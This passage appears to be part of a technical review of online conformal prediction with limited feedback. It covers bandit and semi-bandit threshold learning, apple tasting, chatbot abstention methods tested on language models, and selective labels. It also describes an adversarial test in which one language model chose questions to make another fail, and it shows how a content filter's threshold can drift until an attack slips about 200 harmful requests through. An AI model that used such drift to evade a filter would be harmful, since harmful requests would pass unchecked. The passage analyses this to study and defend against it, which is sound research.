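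Because the threshold never rises, the method also needs stable data. If the scores drift upwards after the threshold has settled, and 30% of them now exceed it, the prediction sets will keep missing the true label 30% of the time.

### One guess per round

Sometimes a system can check only one label at a time rather than a whole set. For example, an insurer may pay for only one diagnostic test at a time. A positive test confirms the suspected cause, but a negative one does not reveal the real cause. Wang and Qiao modelled this case in *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (2024). In each round, their system forms a prediction set and guesses a single label at random, with known probabilities. The only feedback is whether the guess was right. After a wrong guess, there is generally no way to determine whether the set contained the true label, so the basic update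 cannot run.

Wang and Qiao returned to inverse probability weighting. For each class k, let π(k) be the probability of guessing k in the current case. Define

Δ(k) = 1/π(k) if the system guessed k and k was right, and 0 otherwise.

If the true label is k, the system guesses it with probability π(k), so Δ(k) is 1 on average. If the true label is something else, Δ(k) is always 0. On average, then, Δ(k) equals the indicator that the system cannot observe. Each class has its own threshold r(k), which moves by

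η × Δ(k) × (err(k) − α),

where err(k) is 1 if the score of k is above r(k). A wrong guess moves nothing. With ten classes and uniform guesses, a correct guess happens in one round out of ten and moves the threshold of that class ten times as far as the plain rule would.

In this method, the chance of seeing a label depends on the label, which ordinarily makes the weights wrong. A system that guesses according to its model might name the true label with probability 0.8 in an easy case and 0.1 in a hard one. But the system chose these probabilities itself for every possible label, so once a guess proves correct, it can use the inverse of the probability as the weight, which is 1.25 in the easy case and 10 in the hard one. This requires every label to have some chance of being guessed, a condition that a fixed prediction set in a document search fails because labels outside the set have no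 chance.

Separate thresholds for each class keep the system from often missing a rare disease while covering common ones, which is a stronger goal than overall coverage. The theorem assumes independent draws and bounds the coverage gap of class k by two terms, one for how far the threshold has moved and one for random variation. For ten equally common classes, uniform guesses, α = 0.05 and a million rounds, the random term is 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure; the standard deviation of the random variation in that example is only about 0.2 points.

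Wang and Qiao tested the method on three image datasets: CIFAR10, SVHN, and CIFAR100 with its labels merged into 20 groups. Each run had about 6,000 batches of 256 images, or 1.5 million guesses, and the network learned from the same weighted feedback. Coverage approached 95% in each class, and the prediction sets became smaller over time. The network learned faster when it guessed according to its own probabilities than when it guessed uniformly. Combining four step sizes, from 0.1 to 0.0001, removed the need to tune the step size. When the network guessed according to its own probabilities, the combination produced prediction sets only slightly larger than those from a tuned step size.

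### When low regret implies coverage

Low regret does not imply correct coverage in general, but it does for some data. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth distinguished these cases in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025).

Low regret on the quantile loss keeps average coverage near its target if the scores are independent draws from one reasonably smooth distribution and the learner picks each threshold without looking at the current case. For uniform scores between 0 and 1, the expected loss at threshold r exceeds the minimum by (r − r*)²/2, while coverage is off by r − r*. If expected regret is g per round, the average coverage gap is therefore at most √(2g). This guarantee is weak because of the square root. For example, a total regret of √T over T = 10,000 rounds is only 0.01 per round, but it allows a gap of 14 percentage points.

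When an adversary chooses the data, low regret no longer implies correct coverage. Ramalingam and colleagues give an example with a coverage target of 50%. The true score is 0.5 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and the learner sets its threshold to 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. Its quantile loss is 0.05 in every round, while the best fixed threshold has an average loss of 0.125, so the learner has negative regret even though it never covers the outcome.

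Stable data do not prevent the problem if the learner can see each case before it picks a threshold. Suppose cases arrive in random order, half of type A with a score of 0.5 and half of type B with a score of 1. A learner that picks a threshold of 0.4 for type A and 0.9 for type B reproduces the example exactly.

Swap regret, a stronger notion, compares the learner with an alternative that may replace each threshold it played with another, for instance 0.5 wherever it played 0.4. In the example, this replacement would have lowered the loss by 0.05 per round, so the learner's swap regret is large. Ramalingam and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage among the rounds that used each threshold. This property also rules out reaching the target coverage by mixing full and empty sets.

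The 2021 guarantee follows from the final value of the threshold and does not rely on either kind of regret. Ramalingam and colleagues extended that argument to follow the regularised leader, a large family of learning algorithms. Each algorithm adds a penalty function to its past losses, and the slope of this penalty at the final parameters, divided by T, bounds the coverage gap. For gradient descent, the slope is the final threshold divided by η, which gives the familiar bound.

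### Thresholds as arms of a bandit

In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), Yang, Kim and Park nevertheless tried to derive a coverage guarantee from a regret bound for adversarial data. They replaced the quantile loss with their own loss, an idea they took from work on language models that may decline to answer.

Their method treats the choice of a threshold as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines: in each round a player pulls one of several arms and sees only what that arm pays. Here the arms are K thresholds on a grid. The algorithm keeps a running total G(r) of the estimated gains of each threshold and picks r with probability

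(1 − γ) × exp(ηG(r)) / (sum of exp(ηG) over all K thresholds) + γ/K.

These are called exponential weights. Thresholds with good records soon get most of the weight, and the small share γ makes the algorithm sometimes try the others. The starting point was EXP3.P, a 2002 algorithm whose regret bound holds with high probability even if an adversary reacts to the learner's past choices.

EXP3.P uses only the result of the chosen arm, but semi-bandit feedback can also reveal the results of other arms. For example, the arms might be thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with 0.6 chosen. After a hit, the true score is known. If it is 0.35, every threshold from 0.4 up would have hit and every threshold from 0.3 down would have missed. After a miss, the score is above 0.6, so thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 would also have missed, but the results for 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 remain unknown.

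The main algorithm, OCP-Unlock+, uses all of this. Where a threshold's loss is unknown, it fills in roughly the loss of a miss, slightly reduced for larger sets, and adds a bonus that is greatest for thresholds it seldom picks. It treats the threshold of 1.0 the same way, even though that threshold's set contains every answer and so cannot miss.

### What Lemma 1 proves

The main part of the loss depends only on whether the prediction set contains the label. It equals α(2 − α) if the set contains the label and 1 − α(1 − α) if it doesn't, or 0.2775 and 0.8725 for α = 0.15. A second part penalises large sets, but its weight shrinks to zero as the horizon T grows.

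Lemma 1 is supposed to turn a regret bound for this loss into a coverage guarantee. Writing m for the share of misses, it reads

m − α ≤ regret/T + S + αmC.

S collects the size penalties, and Yang and colleagues describe S + αmC as an error term that vanishes in the long run. They define C, however, through the miss rate itself:

C = (1 − α)/α − (1 − m)/m.

Substituting this gives

αmC = (1 − α)m − α(1 − m) = m − α.

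So part of the error term equals the excess miscoverage that the lemma is meant to limit. Subtracting it from both sides leaves 0 ≤ regret/T + S, which doesn't limit the miss rate. For a learner with a 15% target that missed half the time, this part alone would add 0.35 to the error term.

The proof in the paper's appendix contains a better result. It compares the learner with the threshold that returns every answer, and drops a positive term just before the end. Keeping that term repairs the lemma. A miss costs (1 − α)(1 − 2α) more than a hit, and the full set always hits, so the learner's misses alone add m(1 − α)(1 − 2α) per round to its regret. Allowing for the size penalties,

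m ≤ (regret/T + S) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2α)).

This is a real bound for any target below 50%. But if regret per round and S both go to zero, the miss rate also goes to zero, not to α. Yang and colleagues are right that low regret secures long-run coverage of at least 1 − α. It does so because the loss ultimately favours sets that almost never miss, whatever target the user chose.

The bound is too weak to be useful at realistic horizons. With 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, one term of the regret theorem, 4.15√(K ln K / T), is 0.60 times the range of the loss. In the repaired lemma, that term alone permits a miss rate of 60%, and the size penalties add to this. Yang and colleagues' measurements for a 20% target on ImageNet imply that S was about 0.13, which would permit a miss rate of 27% even with zero regret.

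### Results beside full feedback

Yang and colleagues ran 50 trials of 50,000 rounds on each of two datasets. On ImageNet, they targeted a 15% miss rate and used 200 thresholds. On the second dataset, which records aircraft wing noise, they targeted 10% and used 20 thresholds. For the tests with shifting data, they changed the scale of the ImageNet scores every 10,000 rounds and changed the distribution of the wing inputs after a third of the run. Set size is the number of labels for ImageNet and the interval length for the wing data.

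| Data and target | Algorithm | Stable: misses | Stable: set size | Shifting: misses | Shifting: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 15% | EXP3.P, adapted | 21.4% | 20.3 | 22.8% | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, 15% | OCP-Unlock+ | 17.3% | 29.9 | 20.0% | 39.1 |
| Wing noise, 10% | EXP3.P, adapted | 6.4% | 14.1 | 8.4% | 16.0 |
| Wing noise, 10% | OCP-Unlock+ | 5.4% | 13.5 | 7.2% | 15.8 |

The extra information brought the ImageNet miss rate closer to the target but also made the prediction sets larger. The full-feedback baseline was the 2022 method of Bastani and colleagues, which sees the true label in every round. On both stable and shifting ImageNet data, it came close to the target with the smallest sets. On the stable wing data, its miss rate was the closest to the target and its sets were again the smallest. Its miss rate stayed near the target after the wing data shifted. Yang and colleagues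 call OCP-Unlock+ comparable to this baseline, but on the shifting ImageNet data OCP-Unlock+ missed a third more often than the target allowed. Ge and colleagues' method kept its miss rate below the target on stable ImageNet data, as its theory predicts, but adapted poorly when the scores shifted.

With a 10% target, the results of longer runs are consistent with the repaired lemma. On ImageNet, the miss rate of OCP-Unlock+ fell from 13.1% to 11.6% as the horizon grew from 50,000 to 70,000 rounds, while the average set grew from 47 to 55 labels. On the stable wing data, the miss rate was 6.2% after 30,000 rounds and lower after 50,000. But with targets of 30% and 40% on ImageNet, the miss rate rose slightly with the horizon. At those targets a miss is penalized only 0.28 or 0.12 more than a hit, so the size penalty has more influence.

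The comparison did not include the basic update, which needs less feedback than OCP-Unlock+. With B = 1, η = 0.05 and 50,000 rounds, the basic update's miss rate is guaranteed to be within about 0.0004 of the target, so it would have stayed between 14.9% and 15.1% on ImageNet, whatever the data. Any advantage of exponential weights here must therefore be smaller prediction sets.

### Coverage from the update, savings from the bandit

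*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more cleanly, using the 2021 update for coverage and bandit methods only to reduce cost. In its main example, a ride-hailing platform asks some of the nearby drivers whether they are available. Asking more drivers makes a match more likely but disturbs more people. The platform learns whether the request led to a match and what the attempt cost, but not which other drivers would have accepted.

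This is bandit feedback, and the learner does not see the true label even when the prediction set contains it. The learner still receives feedback in every round, unlike in the setting of Skalse and colleagues, where deploying a set yields no feedback.

The platform has n selection rules to choose from, such as different distance limits, and they include "ask everyone" and "ask no one". The method maintains a price λ for success and picks the rule with the lowest value of

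estimated cost − λ × estimated success rate.

Its estimates are deliberately optimistic for rules that it has seldom tried. The price follows the 2021 update, with a failure to find a driver as the miss:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(err(t) − α).

Failures raise λ, which makes the method favor more reliable rules even if they ask more people. If λ reaches an upper limit Λ, the method asks everyone, and if λ falls to zero or below, it asks no one. These forced choices keep λ bounded. Summing the updates to λ then shows that, after the method has tried each rule once, the average error over L rounds is within (Λ + 2η)/(ηL) of the target.

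Standard bandit algorithms would cap λ at Λ and keep playing whichever rule looks best. Gollapudi and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee, because further failures at the limit no longer change λ. They simulated 2,000 rounds with a success target of 50% and a cheap rule that worked except between rounds 800 and 1,300. The capped algorithm reached the limit but kept using the cheap rule, whose record still looked good. Its success rate did not recover even after the rule started working again. The method with forced choices switched to the safe rule at the limit and made up for the failures.

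They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 images, with lists of up to 100 labels and a coverage target of 80%. At first the true label was always among the classifier's top five. Then they switched to images whose true label ranked 80th or lower, so that only the complete list contained it. Their method soon returned to the target by using the complete list often enough. After the switch, it either offered all 100 labels or missed the true one in each round, so its coverage was correct only in the long-run sense.

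For stable data, the expected extra cost over the lowest-cost policy that meets the target grows no faster than √(nT log(nT)). The proof sets η to 1/√T and Λ to C/α, where C is the cost of choosing everything. These settings make the coverage bound weaker than that of a well-tuned threshold update. With C = 1 and α = 0.1, the coverage bound is 0.10 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

Thresholds can take any value, so this method requires restricting them to a grid. With the best grid, the extra loss is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Gollapudi and colleagues also analysed the basic threshold update using only the success bit, with no information about the loss. On stable data, its extra loss over the best fixed threshold is of order T^(3/4), if coverage rises steadily with the threshold and expected loss does not jump. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates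 amount to 0.01 and 0.03 per round after a million rounds. The √T rate for semi-bandit feedback amounts to 0.001, though for a different loss.

The best policy in the T^(2/3) result may mix rules at random, which can favor uneven service. Suppose a list of 20 documents contains the right one 96% of the time. Showing the list in 15 of every 16 searches and nothing in the other gives 90% coverage with an average of 18.75 documents. If a fixed threshold needs 19 documents to reach 90%, the mixture counts as the better policy, even though one user in 16 gets an empty page.

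## 2025 to 2026: outcomes seen only for the questions a system answers

A chatbot that answers a question may get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. If it replies "I don't know", no one finds out whether its answer would have been right. Computer scientists studied this kind of feedback, called apple tasting, long before chatbots.

### Apple tasting

The name "apple tasting" comes from work by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long that began in 1992. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) describe the example of a packaging plant worker who learns to recognise bad apples by sight and can check an apple only by tasting it. In the version in *Apple Tasting*, by Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), eating a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only eating an apple reveals whether it was rotten.

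A learner that discards every apple that looks bad can therefore repeat the same mistake forever, so it must sometimes eat one. Suppose that with full feedback it would eat at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. Helmbold and colleagues converted such a learner into one that makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes on average over T apples. The second term reflects a trade-off. If the learner eats each bad-looking apple with probability p, it eats up to pT rotten ones. Each error that full feedback would correct at once now costs about 1/p good apples before the learner discovers it, or M₋/p in all. The sum of the two costs is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋). With M₊ = M₋ = 4 and T = 10,000, the learner eats 2% of the bad-looking apples and makes up to 404 mistakes, compared with 8 under full feedback.

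Whether this cost is avoidable depends on what the learner knows in advance. If it knows that exactly one of infinitely many varieties is bad, it can eat every apple until it meets that variety, and it makes only one mistake. If it knows that exactly one variety is good, one mistake is still enough with full feedback, but with apple tasting the number of mistakes grows like √T, because any unfamiliar variety might be the good one. Raman and colleagues proved that when some rule in a known class fits all the outcomes, the worst-case number of mistakes under apple tasting either stays constant or grows like √T or T. With full feedback, only the constant and linear rates are possible. If no rule fits perfectly, regret under apple tasting grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, for every learnable class.

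*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that also chooses the order in which it examines the apples. When a rule fits perfectly, this freedom creates a fourth possible rate, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but at most logarithmically.

### Declining at a known price

A system that incurs a fixed loss c whenever it declines a question knows its loss when it declines, unlike a taster who discards an apple without learning whether that was a mistake. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) uses a feedback graph to represent which losses the system learns. This is a diagram with an arrow from option i to option j if choosing i reveals the loss of j. Each option is an expert that consists of a predictor and a rule for when to decline. If the system answers, it sees the true label and can compute every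 expert's loss. If it declines, it learns only the losses of the experts that would also have declined, all of which are c.

The shape of the graph determines how fast regret must grow. In *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015) proved that regret grows like √(ST), up to logarithms, if each option's loss is visible either after choosing that option or after choosing any other. T is the number of rounds, and S is the size of the largest group of options with no arrows between them. S is 1 with full feedback and equals the number of options with bandit feedback. Apple tasting also has a √T rate, because eating an apple reveals the loss from discarding it. The rate rises to T^(2/3) if the only way to get information is an action that is always a mistake. After a million rounds, regret would then be 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

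For K experts, T questions and a loss of c for each abstention, the algorithm of Cortes and colleagues has an expected regret of at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K). With 1,000 experts, 30,000 questions and c = 0.2, this bound is about 660, or 0.022 per question.

A fixed penalty for abstaining does not determine the error rate. If abstaining carries a penalty of 0.2 and an error carries a penalty of 1, a system minimizes its expected penalty by answering any question with less than a 20% chance of error. The error rate among the answered questions could then be 2% or 19%, depending on the questions.

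### Selective risk

The error rate among answered questions is called selective risk. Offline methods for controlling it are well established. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces them from Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections to a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv. That method picks a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability, provided the data are independent draws from one distribution. (This literature calls the share of answered cases "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set.)

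*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) removed the assumption about the data and used feedback only on the questions the system answered. In its method, ExAUL, a language model drafts an answer to every question, and a scoring function gives the draft a confidence between 0 and 1. The system shows the draft if its confidence is at least r, and otherwise says "I don't know". If the system answers A of T questions and W of those answers are wrong, its selective risk is W/A.

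ExAUL combines errors and refusals in one loss, with a weight λ:

- a correct answer costs 0;
- a wrong answer costs λ/(1 + λ);
- declining costs (1 + λα)/(1 + λ).

Lee and colleagues set λ to √T. For 30,000 questions and a target of 20%, λ is about 173, and the loss is 0.994 for a wrong answer and 0.205 for declining.

### From regret to selective risk

Lemma 1 of the paper turns a regret bound for this loss into a bound on W − αA, the number of wrong answers beyond what the target allows. A short proof compares the system with a threshold that declines everything. Multiply all losses by 1 + λ. The system's total is then λW + (1 + λα)(T − A), and the total for declining everything is (1 + λα)T. The difference is λ(W − αA) − A, which by the definition of regret is at most (1 + λ) × regret. Therefore

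W − αA ≤ (1 + 1/λ) × regret + A/λ.

With λ = √T, dividing by A gives

selective risk − α ≤ 1/√T + (1 + 1/√T) × regret / A.

The lemma holds for any data and any learning algorithm. It has no error term that includes the excess being bounded, whereas the later lemma by Yang and colleagues for prediction sets has one.

The lemma gives only an upper bound on selective risk, and minimizing the loss tends to push that risk well below the target. A question with error probability q is worth answering if qλ < 1 + λα, or equivalently q < α + 1/λ. The loss therefore applies the target to the riskiest question the system answers rather than to the average. When λ is large, the loss is nearly that of Cortes and colleagues with a penalty of α for abstaining.

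For example, suppose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an answer with confidence f is wrong with probability 1 − f. A threshold of 0.6 is enough to meet a target of 20%, since the system then answers 40% of questions and gets 20% of those wrong. But for T = 30,000, the loss is smallest at a threshold of 0.79, where the system answers only 21% of questions and gets 10% of those wrong. Lee and colleagues prove that declining everything is never the best threshold if another one meets the target, but not that the best threshold answers as many questions as the target allows.

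A smaller λ makes the system answer more, but the term A/λ then allows more errors. With λ = 5, the lemma permits a selective risk 20 percentage points above the target even if regret is zero.

### Feedback unlocking

For each question, ExAUL draws a threshold at random from a grid of K values, using exponential weights, as Yang and colleagues did for prediction sets. It builds on Exp3-IX, a standard algorithm that learns only about the threshold it draws and so would learn very slowly with 1,000 thresholds.

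But neighbouring thresholds nearly always lead to the same decision. Suppose the grid runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and an answer has confidence 0.65. If the system draws a threshold of 0.3, it answers, and a thumbs-down shows that every threshold from 0 to 0.6 would have produced the same wrong answer. If it draws 0.8, it declines, as it would have with any threshold from 0.7 up. Lee and colleagues call this reuse of feedback "unlocking".

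Let P be the total probability of all thresholds that would have led to the decision the system made. Each of them receives an estimated loss of

actual loss / (P + γ),

and all other thresholds receive an estimate of zero for that round. This is inverse probability weighting with a small constant γ that limits the size of the weights. For T = 30,000 and K = 1,000, γ is 0.0076, so if the system had only a 2% chance of answering, the weight of an answer is 36 instead of 50.

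The regret bounds below assume 30,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence.

| What the learner uses | Growth of the bound | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the drawn threshold only | √(TK ln K) | More than 40,000 |
| Unlocked feedback | √(T ln K) | About 2,070 |
| Full feedback | √(T ln K) | About 530 |

Total regret cannot exceed 30,000, so the first bound is useless here. Unlocking removes a factor of √K, because any question divides the thresholds into only two groups, those at which the system answers and those at which it declines. In the terms of Alon and colleagues, S is at most 2, however fine the grid is. With unlocking, the bound grows at the same rate as with full feedback but is about four times as large.

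ExAUL does not use all the information it has. The loss from declining does not depend on whether the answer is right, so an answered question reveals the losses of all thresholds, as in the graph of Cortes and colleagues. But ExAUL assigns zero to the thresholds that would have declined. This should make its estimates noisier than necessary, though it does not change the growth rate.

### Few answers, weak guarantee

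In the 30,000-question example, the lemma allows about 2,080 excess wrong answers plus A/173. If the system answers half of the questions, selective risk can exceed the target by up to 14 percentage points. Reducing this margin to one point would take about six million questions if the system still answered half of them.

The total allowance for excess errors grows like √T, however many questions the system answers. If the number of answers also grows only like √T, the bound on selective risk never becomes useful. In the same example with a 20% target, every answer could be wrong without violating the bound until the system has answered about 2,600 questions, or 9% of the total.

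Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give an extreme case. If the model is always wrong, the system should learn to decline everything, but even one early answer makes its selective risk 100%.

A poor confidence score can produce nearly the same result. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 44.5% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tied at the highest confidence, and 14.8% of those were wrong. Any threshold that lets the system answer one of the tied questions lets it answer all of them. For targets below 14.8%, ExAUL therefore moved towards declining everything. The number of excess errors stayed within the theorem's bound, but the selective risk, which is the error rate a user would see among the few remaining answers, exceeded the target.

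### What randomness adds and what it costs

If an adversary can predict the threshold, it can choose a question for which that threshold makes the wrong decision, so no deterministic learner can keep regret low against such an adversary. ExAUL's guarantee holds even if the adversary sees all past thresholds, as long as it cannot see the one drawn for the current round. The basic update from 2021 doesn't require the current threshold to be hidden, but it needs an outcome in every round.

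In apple tasting, how much randomness helps depends on how many mistakes the best rule makes. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) showed that deterministic learners can work, but that they make more mistakes for many classes of rules. If the best rule makes k mistakes over T rounds, a randomised learner makes on the order of k + √T and a deterministic one on the order of √(kT), up to logarithms. For k = 100 and T = 10,000, these expressions equal 200 and 1,000.

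Randomness also keeps the threshold from getting stuck when the system has nearly stopped answering, as the random prompts did for Zhao and colleagues' robot. In ExAUL, each refusal adds only to the estimated loss of the thresholds that would produce a refusal, which slowly makes an answer more likely. ExAUL has no separate schedule of test questions.

Suppose that all questions have the same confidence, the target is 20% and the system currently answers 2% of 30,000 questions. Each refusal raises the odds of answering the next question by about 0.3%, so the odds double after about 220 refusals in a row. A wrong answer lowers the odds by about 42%, and a correct one leaves them unchanged. If the model improves, the system will therefore detect the improvement and start answering more questions.

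The drawback is that users receive some answers in which the system has little confidence. At the start, all thresholds are equally likely, so the system gives an answer in which it has confidence 0.3 about 30% of the time. Such answers later become rare but do not stop. With the same settings, a model that was always wrong would continue to answer two or three questions in a thousand. The system may also answer one user's question but say "I don't know" to another user who asks the same question.

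### Results on stable data

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on two question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They measured confidence by how well an answer agreed with five others sampled from the same model. A third model, GPT-5.4-nano, provided feedback in place of people by comparing each answer with the reference answer. Its verdicts matched human judgments in 92% of about 4,300 cases.

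The next table gives selective risk after 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with a target of 20%.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Plain bandit (Exp3-IX) | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% |

ExAUL met the target with both models, while the plain bandit missed it with both. On TriviaQA, with a target of 5%, ExAUL also came closer to the target than the plain bandit. When Lee and colleagues repeated the data to make runs of three million questions, the plain bandit eventually achieved reliable control. ExAUL's error rates were much lower than the bound in its theorem. Even if the system had answered every question, the bound on selective risk here would have been about 27%, close to GPT-5.4's error rate without any refusals.

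Lee and colleagues describe the full-feedback method as an upper limit on performance, but its lower selective risk is not clearly an advantage. The user had accepted a risk of 20%, and a system with a lower risk may be declining questions it could have answered.

A test on longer answers supports this concern. GPT-5.4-nano wrote answers of three to five sentences, split them into separate claims and judged whether each was true. The methods then decided which of the 3,528 claims to keep. They went through the claims five times, with a target of 30%.

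| Method | Selective risk | Claims declined |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 47.8% | 0% |
| Plain bandit (Exp3-IX) | 35.6% | 41.5% |
| ExAUL | 25.4% | 68.2% |
| Full feedback | 21.1% | 73.8% |

ExAUL kept about 46% of the correct claims and the full-feedback method about 40%, and both went below the target. These results are consistent with a loss that applies the target to the riskiest claim kept instead of the average, although the table does not show how many claims the best threshold could have kept at exactly 30%.

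### Shifts, dialogues and an adversary

When the stream changed from TriviaQA to the harder Natural Questions halfway through, the plain bandit's selective risk rose sharply, while ExAUL still controlled its risk at the 10% target. ExAUL also stayed close to its target when the questions switched between general knowledge and medical exams, but it declined to answer more of the medical questions.

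A lasting imbalance between the datasets made risk harder to control. In streams of 60,000 questions with a target of 10%, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four fifths did. Llama's rose from 8.2% to 13.0%. Across these tests, about 16% to 21% of the answers on Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to harder data, not to a failure of the learner. Like the 2021 bound, their theorem does not cover subgroups.

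In the dialogue test, GPT-5.4-mini read a passage and asked GPT-5.4 questions about it, moving to a new passage after at most ten turns. A second copy of GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers. ExAUL's selective risk fell steadily to about 11% after 15,000 questions, slightly above the 10% target. Without refusals, the risk stayed around 19%.

In the adversarial test, GPT-5.4-mini chose questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions to make the system fail. It could see which earlier questions the system had answered and whether the answers were right. It began with hard questions, and ExAUL responded by declining more often. The adversary then added easy questions on which the answering model had low confidence and hard ones on which it was overconfident. ExAUL still kept selective risk below its 20% target over 15,000 questions. The adversary could not see the algorithm or the confidence scores,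 so this was a much weaker attack than the theorem covers.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also be wrong. On Natural Questions with a 20% target, randomly flipping up to 10% of the verdicts raised ExAUL's selective risk to at most 20.8%, and flipping 20% raised it to at most 22.9%. These tests supplied a verdict for every answer, but many users of a real chatbot press neither button.

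## 2017 to 2026: what blocked cases hide, and what can be controlled without them

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Similarly, a bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a moderator doesn't learn what a removed post would have led to. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. Researchers can observe outcomes only for the defendants who were released, and they are not a random sample because judges chose whom to release.

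Court records rarely contain everything behind that choice. Judges also react to how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, so two people with identical files may differ in ways that affect both the decision and the outcome. The same problem affects AI systems that advise on or make such decisions. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. An automatic filter creates a feedback loop, because its current threshold determines which outcomes are available for setting the next one.

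### How missing outcomes distort measured performance

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated five ways outcomes go missing. They generated 10,000 cases with yes-or-no outcomes, and a model that gave the exact probability of a yes in each case. The model was therefore perfectly calibrated, meaning that about 70% of cases with a predicted risk of 70% turned out to be a yes. They then hid some of the outcomes and measured the model on the rest.

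In the table below, AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, and precision is the share of predicted "yes" cases that are correct.

| Visible outcomes | AUROC | Precision | Measured calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases, with a predicted risk near 50% | 0.68 | 63% | Correct |
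| Mostly easy cases, with a predicted risk near 0% or 100% | 0.91 | 85% | Correct |
| Every "no" but only half of the "yes" cases | 0.84 | 61% | Model seems to overestimate risk |
| Every "yes" but only half of the "no" cases | 0.84 | 86% | Model seems to underestimate risk |

If visibility depends only on a case's inputs, the visible cases at each level of predicted risk still have the right share of "yes" outcomes, so measured calibration stays correct, though less precise where few cases remain. Measured calibration becomes inaccurate when visibility depends on the outcome. For example, if 100 cases have an accurately predicted risk of 50% and half of the "yes" outcomes are missing, 25 "yes" and 50 "no" cases remain, so the measured rate is 33%.

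If "yes" means harmful, missing "yes" cases are the dangerous ones for a filter. Suppose human reviewers also remove some harmful requests for unrecorded reasons. Harmful requests then go missing from the data more often than harmless ones with the same predicted risk. The risk model therefore appears to overestimate risk, and an operator who trusts the measurement will loosen the filter.

Inverse probability weighting recovered the true figures in all five scenarios. But in the last two, the weights depended on the outcome, and Corbin and colleagues knew them only because they had set the probabilities themselves.

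### A loss that needs no outcome from blocked cases

An online filter can still control one error rate without the outcomes of blocked requests. Suppose a service gives each incoming request a risk score between 0 and 1, releases the request if the score is at most 1 − r, and soon learns whether each released request was harmful. At r = 0 the filter releases everything, and above r = 1 it blocks everything.

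Let loss(t) be 1 if request t was both released and harmful, and 0 otherwise. A blocked request has a loss of 0 whatever it contained, so the service can always compute the update from online conformal risk control:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η(loss(t) − α).

By the 2021 proof, the average loss exceeds α by (r(T+1) − r(1)) / (ηT), so it is enough to show that r cannot climb far above 1. It rises only after a harmful release. The filter released that request, so r was at most 1 at the time, and the rise adds η(1 − α). Hence r never exceeds 1 + η(1 − α) if it starts between 0 and 1, and

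average harm ≤ α + (1 + η) / (ηT).

For α = 2%, η = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the last term is 1.05/500, or 0.21 percentage points, so at most 221 of the 10,000 requests can be both released and harmful. This holds even if an attacker designs every request after seeing the threshold.

The bound is one-sided, like the one that Lekeufack and colleagues proved for decisions. If every request is harmless, r keeps falling by ηα = 0.001 per round, even below zero. Starting from r = 0, it reaches −10 after 10,000 harmless requests. If an attack then begins, about 200 harmful requests pass before the filter blocks one. The average over the whole run is still about 2%, but all the harm occurs during the attack.

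Resetting r to 0 whenever it becomes negative fixes this. A reset can only make the filter more cautious, and the sum of the updates is then at most the net change in r, so the upper bound still holds. The bound also becomes stronger, because it now applies to any stretch of the run. In any 1,000 consecutive rounds, at most 41 harmful requests pass, with 20 allowed by the 2% budget and 21 by the slack.

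### What a low average can hide

This bound averages over all requests, including the blocked ones. If the target is 2% and 5% of requests are released, up to 2/5 = 40% of the released requests can be harmful, ignoring the slack.

This can easily happen with a poor risk model. Suppose 40% of requests are harmful, and the risk scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but are unrelated to harm. Then 40% of released requests are harmful at any threshold, so the update can meet its target only by releasing few requests. The threshold stays near r = 0.95. Out of 10,000 requests, the filter releases about 500, including 200 harmful ones, and blocks about 5,700 harmless ones. If every request were harmful, the filter would release 2% of them.

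The opposite problem arises when most traffic is harmless. If only 1% of requests are harmful, releasing everything causes average harm of 1%. An operator who sets a 2% target, thinking it strict, may therefore end up with a filter that eventually blocks nothing.

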